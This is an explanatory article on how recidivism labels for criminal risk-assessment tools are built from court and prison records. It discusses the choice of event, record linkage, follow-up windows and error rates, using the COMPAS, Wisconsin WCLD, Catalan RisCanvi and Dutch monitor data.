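# How recidivism labels are built from court records

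## Why reoffending has to be inferred from records

Recidivism is a return to crime by someone the justice system has already dealt with for an earlier offence. Courts, prisons and probation services try to predict it, many of them with risk assessment tools, which are statistical models that turn facts about a person, such as age and number of earlier convictions, into a score. In the United States, agencies use these predictions when deciding on sentences, treatment and the terms of community supervision, as Das and Butts describe in *Recidivism* (2026).

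Whoever builds such a tool needs old cases with known outcomes. The dataset records each outcome as a recidivism label, usually 1 if the person counts as having reoffended and 0 if not. To assign the label, the builder picks one earlier case as the starting point (the index case) and searches the records from a set period after it (the follow-up window). The label is 1 if the records show a qualifying new event in that window.

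Researchers have only a few public datasets of this sort. *WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of the same name with about 1.5 million criminal cases from Wisconsin's circuit courts. The news organisation ProPublica compiled files on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to test COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In Europe, Catalonia's prison service assesses the people in its custody with a tool called RisCanvi.

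Labels are used both to train a model and to test it. In training, an algorithm searches for the combination of facts that best separates the 1s from the 0s. In testing, the builder runs the finished model on cases it has not seen and compares the results with the labels. Ash and colleagues trained two simple models on 70% of their cases and tested them on the other 30%. The better one was right 65.9% of the time, meaning only that its prediction matched the label. If the labels share a consistent error, that error will shape the model during training, and the test will then count the model's matching errors as correct.

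### From an offence to a row in a dataset

No dataset records whether a person committed another offence. The National Institute of Justice, in *Measuring Recidivism*, acknowledges that criminologists may have no valid way of measuring whether a crime has occurred. Some researchers ask people what they have done, but people forget, and they have obvious reasons not to be frank with anyone who seems connected to a court. Self-reports can still be useful. *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), from the US National Academies, mentions older studies of drug courts in which self-reports and official records gave largely comparable results. But interviewing the defendants in 1.5 million Wisconsin cases is impractical, so label builders rely on records.

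Suppose a man gets probation for theft in March 2021 and steals a bicycle from outside a shop in June 2022. Several other people have to act before his recidivism label can become 1.

The owner or a witness has to report the theft to the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives results from the large US survey that asks people about crimes against them, including those the police never heard of. In 2024, the police heard of about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations. The figure was 75% for motor vehicle theft but only 25% for "other theft", the survey category that includes bicycle theft. Some victims don't report crimes because they fear reprisal, think the police could do nothing, or find the matter too trivial.

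Even the total those shares are based on is uncertain. In 2024 the survey's organisers gave half the sample the old questionnaire and half a redesigned one. The old version produced a rate of 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, and the new one produced 28.7 (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*).

Next, the police have to connect the theft to the man. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), US police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025. "Cleared" means that they made an arrest or closed the case by "exceptional means", for instance because the suspect had died. Multiplying the share of offences reported by the share of those cleared gives a rough estimate of the share of all offences that police clear. For property crime, 30% times 17% is about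 5%. For violent crime, I use the survey's figure without simple assault because the FBI's category also excludes it. The police heard of 60% of those offences, and 60% times 47% is about 28%. The years and categories do not match exactly, so these results show only orders of magnitude.

These figures are also shares of offences, but a recidivism label applies to a person. If police caught the offender in one property offence out of twenty, and each offence were independent, a man who stole once would have a 5% chance of appearing in the records, and a man who stole ten times would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real arrests are not independent, but other things being equal, a label based on arrests will identify frequent offenders far more often than occasional ones.

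After an arrest, a prosecutor has to file a charge and a court has to convict. Das and Butts note that US states differ in how readily they divert people instead of charging them, especially young people and those with mental illnesses. Among people who left prison in 34 US states in 2012, police had arrested 70.8% for a new crime within five years and courts had convicted 54.4%, according to Bureau of Justice Statistics figures cited by the National Academies. The conviction figure covers only 31 of the states. The gap includes guilty people whose cases failed and people who had done nothing, and the records alone do not distinguish between them.

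Finally, researchers have to obtain the record of the conviction and link it to the right man. Ash and colleagues matched defendants across cases by first name, last name and date of birth, so the match fails if the man changes his name. If he steals the bicycle across the state line in Illinois, the Wisconsin courts have no case to match, and if the law closes his file to the public, the researchers never receive it. The Bureau of Justice Statistics does better here because it links people through fingerprint-based numbers and adds FBI records from other states. Most people who build datasets don't have that access.

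People who committed no new offence can also be labelled 1. Police may arrest the wrong person, and the National Academies say that arrests without convictions can mean officers rounded up "the usual suspects". Court records can treat two people with the same name and birth date as one defendant. A prosecutor may also file a charge during the follow-up window for an offence committed before it began, which is why ProPublica did not count charges for crimes that predated the COMPAS screening.

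When recidivism is measured by returns to prison, it can also include parolees sent back for a technical violation, such as a missed meeting or a failed drug test. In a study of more than 265,000 parole violations in California in 2003–04, cited by the National Academies, 35% were noncriminal. The other 65% involved alleged crimes, so excluding all returns for parole violations would be just as wrong as counting them all as reoffending.

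The National Institute of Corrections holds that any definition of recidivism will underestimate the true rate, because official records show only crimes that led to an arrest or conviction. This is probably right for totals, since many crimes never lead to an arrest, but an individual label can be wrong in either direction.

### Target and proxy

Recidivism labels are meant to show whether a person committed a new offence, but they record a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one of interest. Arrest is a proxy for offending, just as health costs can be a proxy for health needs in medicine. The gap between arrest and offending matters more because it differs from person to person. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied police data on violent offences from 16 US states and found that the chance of arrest varied widely with the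 place and type of offence, and in some comparisons with the offender's race. Two people who are equally likely to reoffend can therefore have different chances of being arrested. The researchers warn that a tool can look fair as a predictor of rearrest and still be unfair as a predictor of reoffending.

Papers disagree about how serious a problem it is to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), which examines whether recidivism models do more than flag young defendants, accepts rearrest within two years as a permissible proxy for its tests but grants that the choice is debatable. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) is more critical and attributes the problem to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy at all. But replacing rearrest with reconviction only substitutes another imperfect proxy,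 because court records don't directly show whether someone reoffended.

Ash and colleagues are plain about their own case. In the datasheet, a structured description that accompanies the dataset, they write that their recidivism labels are not ground truth in the traditional sense but only variables that they themselves defined. ("Ground truth" is the machine-learning term for outcomes that one may take as correct.)

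### What the error rates measure

Most arguments about risk tools are about four percentages, which all depend on the recidivism label. Suppose a model marks each of 100 hypothetical people as high or low risk.

| | Label 1 | Label 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Marked low risk | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of people in the dataset whose label is 1 (40 out of 100, or 40%). The false positive rate is the share of people labelled 0 whom the model marks as high risk (18 out of 60, or 30%). The false negative rate is the share of people labelled 1 whom the model marks as low risk (10 out of 40, or 25%). The positive predictive value is the share of people marked as high risk whose label is 1 (30 out of 48, or 62.5%).

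The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because the same 18 false positives raise the first and lower the second. The false positive rate divides these 18 people by everyone with label 0, while the denominator of the positive predictive value is everyone the model marked as high risk.

The real COMPAS numbers are fairly close to the invented ones. Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*, an online textbook chapter, repeats ProPublica's calculation for 7,214 people, counting scores above 4 out of 10 as "high risk". The base rate is 45.1%, the false positive rate 32.3%, the false negative rate 37.4% and the positive predictive value 61.4%. The chapter also warns that the label records a new charge, which is very different from committing a crime.

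The invented table shows how big that difference can get. Suppose that 20 of the 60 people with label 0 committed a new offence and nobody caught them, and that the model had marked 10 of them as high risk and 10 as low. Measured against actual offending, the base rate is 60%. The model's predictions are the same, but its false positive rate falls from 30% to 20% (8 out of 40), its false negative rate rises from 25% to 33% (20 out of 60), and its positive predictive value rises to 83% (40 out of 48).

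Now suppose instead that the model had marked only 2 of the 20 as high risk. The false positive rate would rise to 40% (16 out of 40). To tell whether a measured error rate is too high or too low, we therefore need to know whom the records miss, not just that they miss a lot of crime. The dataset doesn't include that information.

### The decisions behind a label

Das and Butts find no universal standard for measuring recidivism. Police track rearrests, probation offices track revocations, prison administrators track readmissions, and in general agencies monitor whatever data they can easily get. Anyone building a label from court records has to make at least six decisions.

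1. Which event counts? It might be an arrest, a charge, a conviction or a return to prison, and there is a further choice about minor matters. ProPublica left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.
2. How does one decide that two records belong to the same person? Names and birth dates are cheap and fallible. Fingerprints are better, if one can get them.
3. On what date does the follow-up window open? Arrest, risk screening, judgment and release from custody are all possible. In WCLD it opens at judgment.
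4. How long does the window stay open? Ash and colleagues took two years, which they call the usual choice.
5. What happens when the data run out? A person whose index case closed six months before the last available record has had only six months in which to acquire a new one. This is censoring: observation ends before anyone can know whether the event would have happened. A 0 for such a person would claim too much. With records that stopped in 2020, Ash and colleagues left out cases that closed after 2018.
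6. What about time in custody? Someone who spends the whole window in jail has little opportunity to steal a bicycle, and a 0 may reflect only the locked door. Ash and colleagues knew what sentences judges had imposed but not how long anyone actually served, and they released two versions of the label that treat long sentences differently.

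## Choosing which recorded event counts as a new offence

If police catch the man who stole the bicycle, the theft can leave up to four records: an arrest, a charge, a conviction and a prison admission. Any of the four could set his label to 1, and according to *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a study of inconsistent predictions by risk tools, no generally accepted legal definition settles which one should. One Bureau of Justice Statistics report gave four rates instead of one for people leaving prison: rearrest, reconviction, a new prison sentence, and return to prison with or without a new sentence.

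Each recorded event usually depends on earlier ones, as a conviction does on an arrest. A label based on convictions therefore usually misses the offences that a label based on arrests misses, as well as those that led to an arrest but no conviction. The choice of event also affects how often someone who committed no new offence is wrongly labelled 1.

| Event | Offences it misses | What it wrongly includes |
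|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Those that nobody reports or the police never solve | Arrests of people who did nothing |
| Charge | The same, plus cases that prosecutors decline or divert | Charges against people who did nothing |
| Conviction | The same, plus cases that collapse or still await a verdict | Wrongful convictions, including guilty pleas by innocent people |
| Return to prison | The same, plus convictions that end in a fine or probation | Returns for technical violations, or for crimes older than the index case |

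### Arrests or convictions

Arrests are useful because they come soon after the offence and miss the fewest offences. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, used them in a 2009 study of its own score. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the company defined recidivism as "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing", which is stricter than an arrest alone. ProPublica refers to "a new arrest within two years" in one place and to new charges in another, and it took its criminal records from the county court clerk. "Rearrest" in the COMPAS data therefore lies somewhere between the first two rows of the table.

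The US Sentencing Commission has used a wider definition. As *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) describes it, a person counts as a recidivist after a reconviction, a rearrest without a conviction, or a revocation of supervision, in the first two years back in the community. This catches nearly everything the records hold, including the innocent man whom police arrested by mistake and the parolee who missed a meeting. (The same paper lists people with an arrest but no conviction among those the definition leaves out, which can't be right, since they are its second category.)

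In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) argue for counting convictions rather than rearrests as new offences. They worked with Catalonia's Department of Justice to build new labels for RisCanvi. Their first reason is that an arrest, unlike a conviction, has not passed through a court's scrutiny. Their second is that police often arrest some demographic groups at higher rates than others, so a model that learns from arrests can reinforce that pattern. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against this kind of feedback loop.

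I find the first reason more convincing than the second, and an invented example shows why. Two groups each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom commit a new offence. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A but a quarter of those in group B. They also arrest 40 innocent people in A and 10 in B. Courts then convict three quarters of the arrested offenders and acquit all the innocent people.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
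|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 | 1.0 |
| People with a new arrest | 240 | 110 | 2.2 |
| People with a new conviction | 150 | 75 | 2.0 |

Using convictions removes all 50 innocent people from those labelled 1, but it raises the number of missed offenders from 200 to 250 in group A and from 300 to 325 in group B. Group A still looks twice as criminal as group B, because courts can convict only the people whom police bring to them.

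Convictions also depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts. If prosecutors in group B's district drop more cases, so that only half of the guilty there are convicted, the ratio rises to 3. If prosecutors in group A's district drop more cases instead, the ratio falls. Switching from arrests to convictions therefore won't necessarily shrink the gap between groups.

Convictions also vary in how much scrutiny the evidence received. In Wisconsin, a judge can sentence a defendant immediately after a plea of guilty or no contest, as Ash and Marangon explain in *Judging Disparities* (2024). The court convicts these defendants without a trial to test the evidence.

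Singh and Castillo build a narrower label than reconviction. RisCanvi predicts "penal recidivism", which means that a court sentences the person to prison and the person enters prison to serve the sentence. Someone who reoffends and gets a fine has a label of 0. As *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* notes, not all reconvictions lead to reincarceration, so this kind of label also depends on how judges choose sentences.

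In the Wisconsin cases that Ash and Marangon studied, judges incarcerated 37% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants. Part of that difference reflects the charges, but a gap of about five percentage points remained among defendants with similar charges and similar predicted risk in the same county and year. If a Wisconsin label required a new sentence of incarceration, it would therefore count Black defendants as reoffending more often than similar white defendants facing similar new charges.

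### Linking an event to a person

Whichever event the builder chooses, they have to match it to the right person. ProPublica joined COMPAS scores from the Broward County sheriff to about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk, using first name, last name and date of birth. Researchers at Florida State University had used the same method in a 2010 study of COMPAS in the county.

Staff sometimes enter a name or birth date incorrectly, so ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases. It found faulty matches in 15 of them, or 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. If that rate holds for the 7,214 people in its main table of error rates, about 270 of them have a faulty match, with a range of about 140 to 400.

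A missed link can turn a true 1 into a 0, and a false link can do the reverse. People with common names are more likely to be linked to someone else's record. Women are probably more likely than men to have a link to their own record missed, because more of them change their names when they marry or divorce.

Ash and colleagues matched on the same three fields, within Wisconsin only. They do not give an error rate, but about 5.6% of their defendants are listed under more than one race in different cases. They suspect poor data quality, which probably explains most of these inconsistencies, since the agency that files a case usually records its own impression of the defendant's race. But some of these "defendants" may be two people with the same name and birthday who were wrongly matched.

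An alternative to exact matching is probabilistic matching, which CJARS, a collection of criminal justice records at the University of Michigan, uses. Probabilistic matching scores how well two records agree across several fields and links them if the score is high enough, so one misspelled surname need not prevent a link. Lowering the threshold finds more of the true links but also creates more false ones.

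### Which new cases count

Anyone building a recidivism label has to identify the original case before looking for a new offence. In Broward County, COMPAS scores were not reliably linked to particular cases, so ProPublica treated a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the COMPAS assessment as the index case. It excluded people with no such case from the analyses that needed case details. Calculating error rates did not require those details, which is partly why the table of error rates covers 7,214 people while the main regression covers 6,172.

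ProPublica then excluded four kinds of event from the new offences:

- traffic tickets
- some violations of municipal ordinances
- arrests for failing to appear at a court hearing
- charges for crimes committed before the COMPAS screening

The third exclusion makes sense for COMPAS, which has a separate score for the risk of failing to appear. Counting missed hearings as recidivism would have tested the recidivism score against an outcome that the other score is meant to predict.

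The Wisconsin label is broader in this respect. Ash and colleagues removed cases that involved only forfeitures, which are not crimes, but they do not describe excluding traffic crimes or missed hearings. Criminal traffic cases make up a quarter of the dataset, and driving with a revoked or suspended licence is the most common kind. Bail jumping, the Wisconsin offence of breaking bail conditions, can consist of missing a court date. It accounts for 10% of felony cases and 9% of misdemeanour cases. The same conduct could therefore produce a 0 in Broward County and a 1 in Wisconsin, which is a good reason not to compare the two base rates directly.

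A new case in WCLD probably has to end in a conviction to count as a new offence, though Ash and colleagues never say so outright. They removed dismissed cases during pre-processing and write that they did not use the information excluded at that step. In discussing the label's limits, they also mention that convictions do not faithfully represent criminality. In an earlier paper on the same records, *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Goel and Ash (2022) call the rows "convicted criminal cases".

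Some of the 1s could still have come from dismissed cases. The search for new cases used records from after 2018, which do not have rows of their own in the published dataset, so it must have run on a larger file. That file may still have contained dismissed cases.

Anyone with the dataset could test whether a new case counts only if it ends in a conviction, because each defendant has a pseudonymous identifier. If only convictions counted, nearly everyone with a label of 1 whose index case closed in, say, 2010 should have another row within the next few years. If many did not, the label would also be counting cases that the published dataset leaves out.

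If the label requires a conviction, it will miss some offences near the end of the records. If someone's index case closed in December 2018, their follow-up window ran to December 2020, and Ash and colleagues finished collecting data by February 2021. A theft in November 2020 would count only if a court convicted the person very quickly. The court website's data may also lag behind the courts. Wisconsin DOJ's dashboard *2025 Wisconsin Act 45*, which draws on the same source, carries a warning about this.

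### Crimes from before the index case

A case filed after a person is sentenced may concern an earlier offence. Suppose a court gives a woman probation on 1 March 2015, and in May a prosecutor files a case about a cheque she forged in January. She has committed no offence since her sentence. Her label is 0 if the builder uses the offence date, but 1 if the builder uses the filing date.

Using the conviction date can also miss a real offence. Suppose another woman gets probation on the same day, steals from a shop in January 2017 and is convicted in June 2017. With a two-year window, her label is 1 based on the offence date but 0 based on the conviction date.

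Reoffending should be measured by the date of the offence, but not every dataset includes it. Criminal Justice Datasheets, an online collection of dataset descriptions, lists the fields in the Neulaw criminal records, which cover several US jurisdictions. The New York City file gives the month and year of the offence. The Miami-Dade file gives the dates of the arrest and of the opening and closing of the case, but not the date of the offence. Someone building labels from the Miami-Dade file therefore could not apply ProPublica's fourth exclusion properly.

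Ash and colleagues don't say which date field WCLD uses for the new case. They write that they measured whether the defendant "would commit a crime" within two years of judgment, which suggests the date of the offence. Readers can't check this in the published data because all event dates were removed to protect defendants' privacy.

In later work with the same court records, Ash and Marangon describe a label that covers two years from release in their main text and two years from the previous crime in an appendix. Yet their model's accuracy and error rates for white and Black defendants match those in the WCLD paper to four decimal places, so both papers presumably used the same label. If so, at least two of the three descriptions, counting the WCLD paper's, must be imprecise. Checking the database commands that Ash and colleagues offer to provide would be the surest way to find out which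 definition was used.

The same problem is more serious when the recorded event is a return to prison. Trials can take years, and Singh and Castillo explain that a person in Catalonia may finish one prison sentence and later go back to prison for a crime committed before that sentence began. A rule based only on a second admission would count this person as a recidivist.

### The RisCanvi labelling algorithm

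Catalan officials used to apply the legal rules by hand, which was slow and prone to error. Singh and Castillo turned the rules into an algorithm and published a condensed 18-line version. The algorithm takes as input a person, their release date, and the number of the legal procedure that led to the sentence they just served.

- **Lines 1–2** set the shortest known time to a new crime to infinity and the limit to five years.
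- **Line 3** starts a loop through all the person's cases.
- **Lines 4–5** skip any case with the same procedure number as the sentence just served. This is the index case.
- **Lines 6–8** deal with convictions. The algorithm keeps only the crimes in the case that took place after release and notes the date of the earliest.
- **Lines 9–10** deal with preventive detention, in which a court holds someone in custody without a conviction. Here the algorithm notes the date when the detention began.
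- **Lines 11–13** skip cases with any other outcome, such as an acquittal.
- **Lines 14–17** check that the date falls after release and work out how long after. If this is the shortest time so far, the algorithm stores it, and then moves on to the next case.
- **Line 18** returns "true", meaning that the person is a recidivist, if the shortest time is under five years.

Consider a man who leaves prison on 1 June 2012 and has four cases in the database.

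| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary in 2009 | He has just served the sentence | Skipped as the index case |
| Robbery in February 2010 | Conviction and return to prison in 2013 | No effect, because the crime came before release |
| Theft in May 2016 | Conviction and return to prison in 2018 | Counts, at three years and 11 months |
| Fraud in 2011 | Preventive detention from March 2014, no verdict yet | Counts, at 21 months |

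The robbery illustrates the algorithm's main purpose, because counting returns to prison would have misclassified this case. The theft shows that a conviction can come after the five years end, as long as the crime was committed within that period.

The algorithm counts the fraud as a new offence, although it took place before the man's release, because it uses only the date of detention. Singh and Castillo don't explain this rule, but perhaps the database has no reliable crime date until a court reaches a verdict. They mention that the printed version of the algorithm leaves out finer details, so the full program may exclude such cases. If it doesn't, counting preventive detention brings in some crimes committed before release, along with some people whom a court will later acquit. That is in tension with the argument that convictions are better than arrests because courts have tested them.

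The condensed version also has no line that checks whether the person returned to prison, although the definition of penal recidivism requires a return. The most likely reason is that the database holds only cases that led to custody.

Singh and Castillo wrote a first version of these rules from the legal definition and gave the resulting labels to researchers at the Department of Justice who specialise in how sentences are carried out. The researchers checked a random sample and explained each mistake. Singh and Castillo changed the rules accordingly, ran the algorithm again and sent back the new labels, repeating the process until the labels fully matched the researchers' judgments. They then compared the algorithm's output with existing labels for all releases between 2010 and 2015, and report that it reproduced the official protocol exactly.

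This is much stronger evidence than most builders can offer that a label follows its definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is right. The researchers and the officials who produced the earlier labels followed the same protocol, so if it wrongly counts a 2011 fraud as a new crime, they would all make the same mistake. They also couldn't see offences that never reached a court.

### Labels for violent offences

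Some recidivism labels cover only certain kinds of new offence, most often violent ones. ProPublica used the FBI's category of violent crime, which covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The two-year base rate was much lower in its sample for violent recidivism, at 16% (652 of 4,020 people), than in its sample for general recidivism, at 46% (2,809 of 6,172).

A flag is less likely to be correct when the outcome is rare. ProPublica found that COMPAS was right about 61% of the people it flagged for general recidivism but only 20% of those it flagged for violent recidivism. Much of this drop would have happened even if the score were equally good at predicting both. If a model kept the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica found for general recidivism (32.3% and 37.4%) while the base rate fell to 16%, 160 out of 1,000 people would have label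 1. The model would flag about 100 of them and about 271 of the other 840, so its positive predictive value would be 100 out of 371, or 27%.

The filter can be hard to apply. The Wisconsin records contain about 45,000 different charge descriptions, and Ash and colleagues knew of no public list that sorted them into violent and non-violent. In September 2023, they used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to sort them. They gave it the FBI's definition and 50 descriptions at a time, and asked for an explanation before each answer. This cost about $150 in total.

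GPT-4's results were uneven. It handled abbreviations and vague descriptions poorly, and sometimes responded that there was too little information. When the researchers submitted the same description again, it could give a different answer, with a plausible explanation each time. They resolved a very small fraction of these conflicts by hand and warn that others may remain. They had no correct answers to compare against, so they could not measure accuracy.

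The prompt may have caused some of the inconsistency. It first lists four offences that make up violent crime, then describes violent crimes as those that involve force or the threat of force. An ordinary punch fits the description but is usually not serious enough to count as aggravated assault, the nearest offence on the list. Battery accounts for 14% of the misdemeanours in WCLD, roughly 92,000 cases, so the violent base rate could be very different depending on which part of the prompt GPT-4 followed. The researchers published its answers and explanations, so users can check the common charges. At this price, they could also easily repeat the exercise with a clearer prompt and a newer model.

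Charges can also change during a case. Ash and colleagues treat a case as violent if any of its charge descriptions is violent, so a man charged with robbery who pleads guilty to theft could count as a violent recidivist if the robbery charge stays on the record. Similarly, under NACM's *NODS for Criminal Cases*, a US standard for court data, a case that begins as a felony remains a felony case even if the prosecutor later drops or reduces every felony charge.

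A violent-offence label doesn't remove the problem of unequal arrest, because the chance of arrest also varies between types of violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues recommend either correcting for these differences or predicting only the crime of interest. Predicting only one crime avoids mixing crimes with different arrest rates, but makes the outcome even rarer.

### Thresholds for serious offences

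The Netherlands has a more systematic set of filters. WODC, the research centre that serves the Dutch justice ministry, has long run the *Recidivism Monitor*, which measures reoffending in the same way for many groups of offenders so that the results are comparable. Verweij, Tollenaar and Berghuis document recent measurements in *Technische toelichting bij recidivemetingen 2010-2022*.

The monitor's general measure falls between a charge and a conviction in strictness. It counts guilty verdicts, cases that the prosecution service settled itself, and cases that have reached the prosecutor but have no outcome yet (WODC, 2017). It excludes "technical" dismissals, such as those made because the evidence is too weak. The measure therefore captures diversion, since a person can count as a recidivist even when the prosecutor chooses not to go to court. But it also counts some pending cases that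 will end in acquittal.

The monitor then applies narrower definitions to the new offence:

- **Serious:** the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, or the law allows pre-trial detention for it.
- **Very serious:** the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least eight years.
- **Custodial:** the court imposed a prison term that was at least partly unconditional.
- **Special:** the crime is of the same kind as the one in the index case.
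- **Specific:** the crime is the same as the one in the index case.

The definition of serious recidivism comes from an English fact sheet by WODC, and the others from the 2017 criteria.

The first two thresholds use the maximum sentence in the statute, while the third uses the sentence the judge imposed. The statutory maximum is the same for everyone who commits a given crime, so a harsh judge can't turn a minor offence into a serious one. But it doesn't distinguish minor from serious instances of the same crime. Simple theft carries up to four years under Dutch law, so stealing a bicycle counts as serious recidivism. The sentence imposed is a better guide to what the person did, but like RisCanvi's requirement of a return to prison, it also reflects the judge's habits and the person's earlier record.

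WCLD users who want a severity threshold for new offences would have to build it themselves. Ash and colleagues rank the most severe charge in each case on a scale from 7 for an unclassified misdemeanour to 21 for the most serious felonies. A user could look up the defendant's next case and set the label to 1 only if its rank is high enough. But 35% of all cases have rank 7, so the scale does little to separate the less serious ones.

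A seriousness threshold applies to the new offence, whereas the sentence-length cutoff in WCLD applies to the index case. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve the length of a sentence. If a judge sentences a man to eight months for theft in the index case, his label is missing in the main version of WCLD because he may have spent too much of the follow-up window in custody. If he instead serves a short sentence and then commits an offence below the seriousness threshold, his label is 0, the same as if he had committed no new offence.

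## Setting the start and length of the follow-up window

After deciding which new events count, the builder must also choose the follow-up window's start and end dates. Changing either date can change a person's label even when the records stay the same.

### Screening, judgment or release

ProPublica started the follow-up window on the day a defendant answered the COMPAS questionnaire, which in Broward County is usually when officers book the person into jail. Ash and colleagues started the window at judgment, and for RisCanvi it starts when the person leaves prison.

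Suppose police arrest a woman for burglary on 4 March 2013. She answers a risk questionnaire the next day and goes home on bail. On 10 September a court convicts her and sends her to jail for four months, and she gets out on 10 January 2014. Police later arrest her for a new offence. The table shows her label with a two-year window for three possible dates of the second arrest.

| Date of the new arrest | Window opens at screening (March 2013) | Window opens at judgment (September 2013) | Window opens at release (January 2014) |
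|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013, while on bail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2015 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| November 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The follow-up window should start when somebody acts on the prediction. Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the label has to include offences committed on bail, which the judge hopes to prevent. When the judge sentences the woman in September, the June 2013 arrest is already part of her history, so it belongs among the predictors. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi when they advise on parole, so the window naturally starts at release.

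The predictors should also describe the person at about the time the window opens. Singh and Castillo took theirs from each person's last RisCanvi evaluation, which staff typically carry out six to nine months before release. Some predictors, such as education, can change with rehabilitation, so they may be out of date when the window opens.

A dataset that mixes prisoners and people on probation needs a start date that works for both. The US Sentencing Commission starts the follow-up window when a person is released from prison or begins probation. The judgment date is a reasonable approximation for people on probation, but it starts the window for prisoners while they are still locked up.

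### Window lengths in use

Two studies of Maryland court records use a one-year follow-up window that starts at an arrest from 2016 to 2018. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) and *Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the label is 1 if police arrest the defendant for a violent offence within that window.

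The US National Institute of Justice released data with three follow-up lengths for a forecasting competition in 2021. According to *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset* (Mohler, 2024), the file covers 25,835 people who left prison in Georgia for parole between 2013 and 2015 and records whether police arrested them within one, two and three years. A researcher can therefore train the same model on the same people with three different windows. The public WCLD file has no event dates, so its users can't build new windows.

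Most state prison systems use a three-year follow-up window. CSG Justice Center's *50 States, 1 Goal* (2026) found that 36 states track everyone released from prison in a given year and count any return to state prison within three years of release.

| Data | Window opens at | Length | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland court records | Arrest | 1 year | Violent rearrest |
| Georgia parole data | Release to parole | 1, 2 and 3 years | Arrest |
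| ProPublica's COMPAS data | Risk screening | 2 years | New charge |
| WCLD | Judgment | 2 years | New criminal case |
| Prison statistics in 36 US states | Release | 3 years | Return to state prison |
| RisCanvi | Release | 5 years | New crime leading to prison |

A longer window raises the base rate only if everything else stays the same. In Wisconsin, 35% of people who left prison in 2021 returned within three years. In WCLD, about 42% of the cases that have a label are marked 1 after only two years. The state's figure counts only returns to prison, whereas a new misdemeanour can be enough for a 1 in WCLD. The groups also differ, since WCLD includes many people whom judges put on probation.

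### The origin of the two-year convention

Ash and colleagues call two years the usual choice, citing ProPublica's analysis and a 2016 report by the Sentencing Commission. ProPublica justified its own choice by citing Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the COMPAS score as predicting "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years" of the assessment. It also cited the Commission's research on federal offenders. The convention in these two datasets therefore goes back to Northpointe's description of its own product and the Commission's research.

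Northpointe's guide was a good reason for ProPublica to use a two-year window, because a commercial score should be tested against the outcome its seller says it predicts. *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's main article, describes two years as the benchmark of the algorithm's creators. But that reason doesn't apply to WCLD, which has no COMPAS scores.

In *Recidivism Among Federal Offenders* (2016), the US Sentencing Commission followed 25,431 people for eight years after they left federal prison or began probation in 2005. Among those arrested again, the median time to the first new arrest was 21 months. About 27% of the whole group had a new arrest within two years and 49.3% within eight, so a two-year window would have caught only 55% of the people arrested within eight years.

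ProPublica also described the finding as being about when people "commit a new crime", but the Commission had measured arrests, including arrests for breaking the conditions of supervision.

The two follow-up windows also start at different times. The Commission's two years began when people returned to the community, while ProPublica's began at screening, often in jail. The woman in the example spends four months of her two years after screening behind bars, so police could arrest her on the street during only 20 months. A finding about the two years after release therefore doesn't justify using a two-year window that starts earlier.

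Two years also suited the records ProPublica had. Its COMPAS scores came from 2013 and 2014, and its court records ran to 1 April 2016. To calculate error rates, it kept only people with two years of data. A three-year window would have limited it to people screened in the first three months of 2013. Practical limits like this probably explain much of the convention's appeal. The Commission, which had access to FBI records, used an eight-year window in the study that others cite to support a two-year one.

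### How rearrests accumulate over time

Official statistics give some idea of what a short window misses. The Bureau of Justice Statistics has run long follow-ups of people who left state prisons in 2005, 2008 and 2012, and these are still the three groups in its online recidivism tool. The Sentencing Commission's newer eight-year study is *Recidivism of Federal Offenders Released in 2010* (Cotter, Semisch and Rutter, 2021). The table gives the share of each group with at least one new arrest by the end of the year shown. A dash means the sources used here give no figure.

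| Years since release | State prisons, 2005 | State prisons, 2008 | State prisons, 2012 | Federal, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 43% | 37% | 18.2% |
| 2 | – | – | – | 28.6% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 62% | 35.4% |
| 5 | – | – | 71% | 43.1% |
| 6 | 79% | – | – | 45.6% |
| 8 | – | – | – | 49.3% |
| 9 | 83% | – | – | – |
| 10 | – | 82% | – | – |

The 2005 column comes from *2018 Update On Prisoner Recidivism* (Alper, Durose and Markman, 2018), which covers 401,288 people. The 2008 figures cover 24 states and come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' ten-year study. The 2012 figures cover 34 states. The one-year and five-year figures for 2012 come from slides by the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2022), and the three-year figure comes from the bureau's summary, reprinted by LexBlog (2021). The federal study covers 32,135 people.

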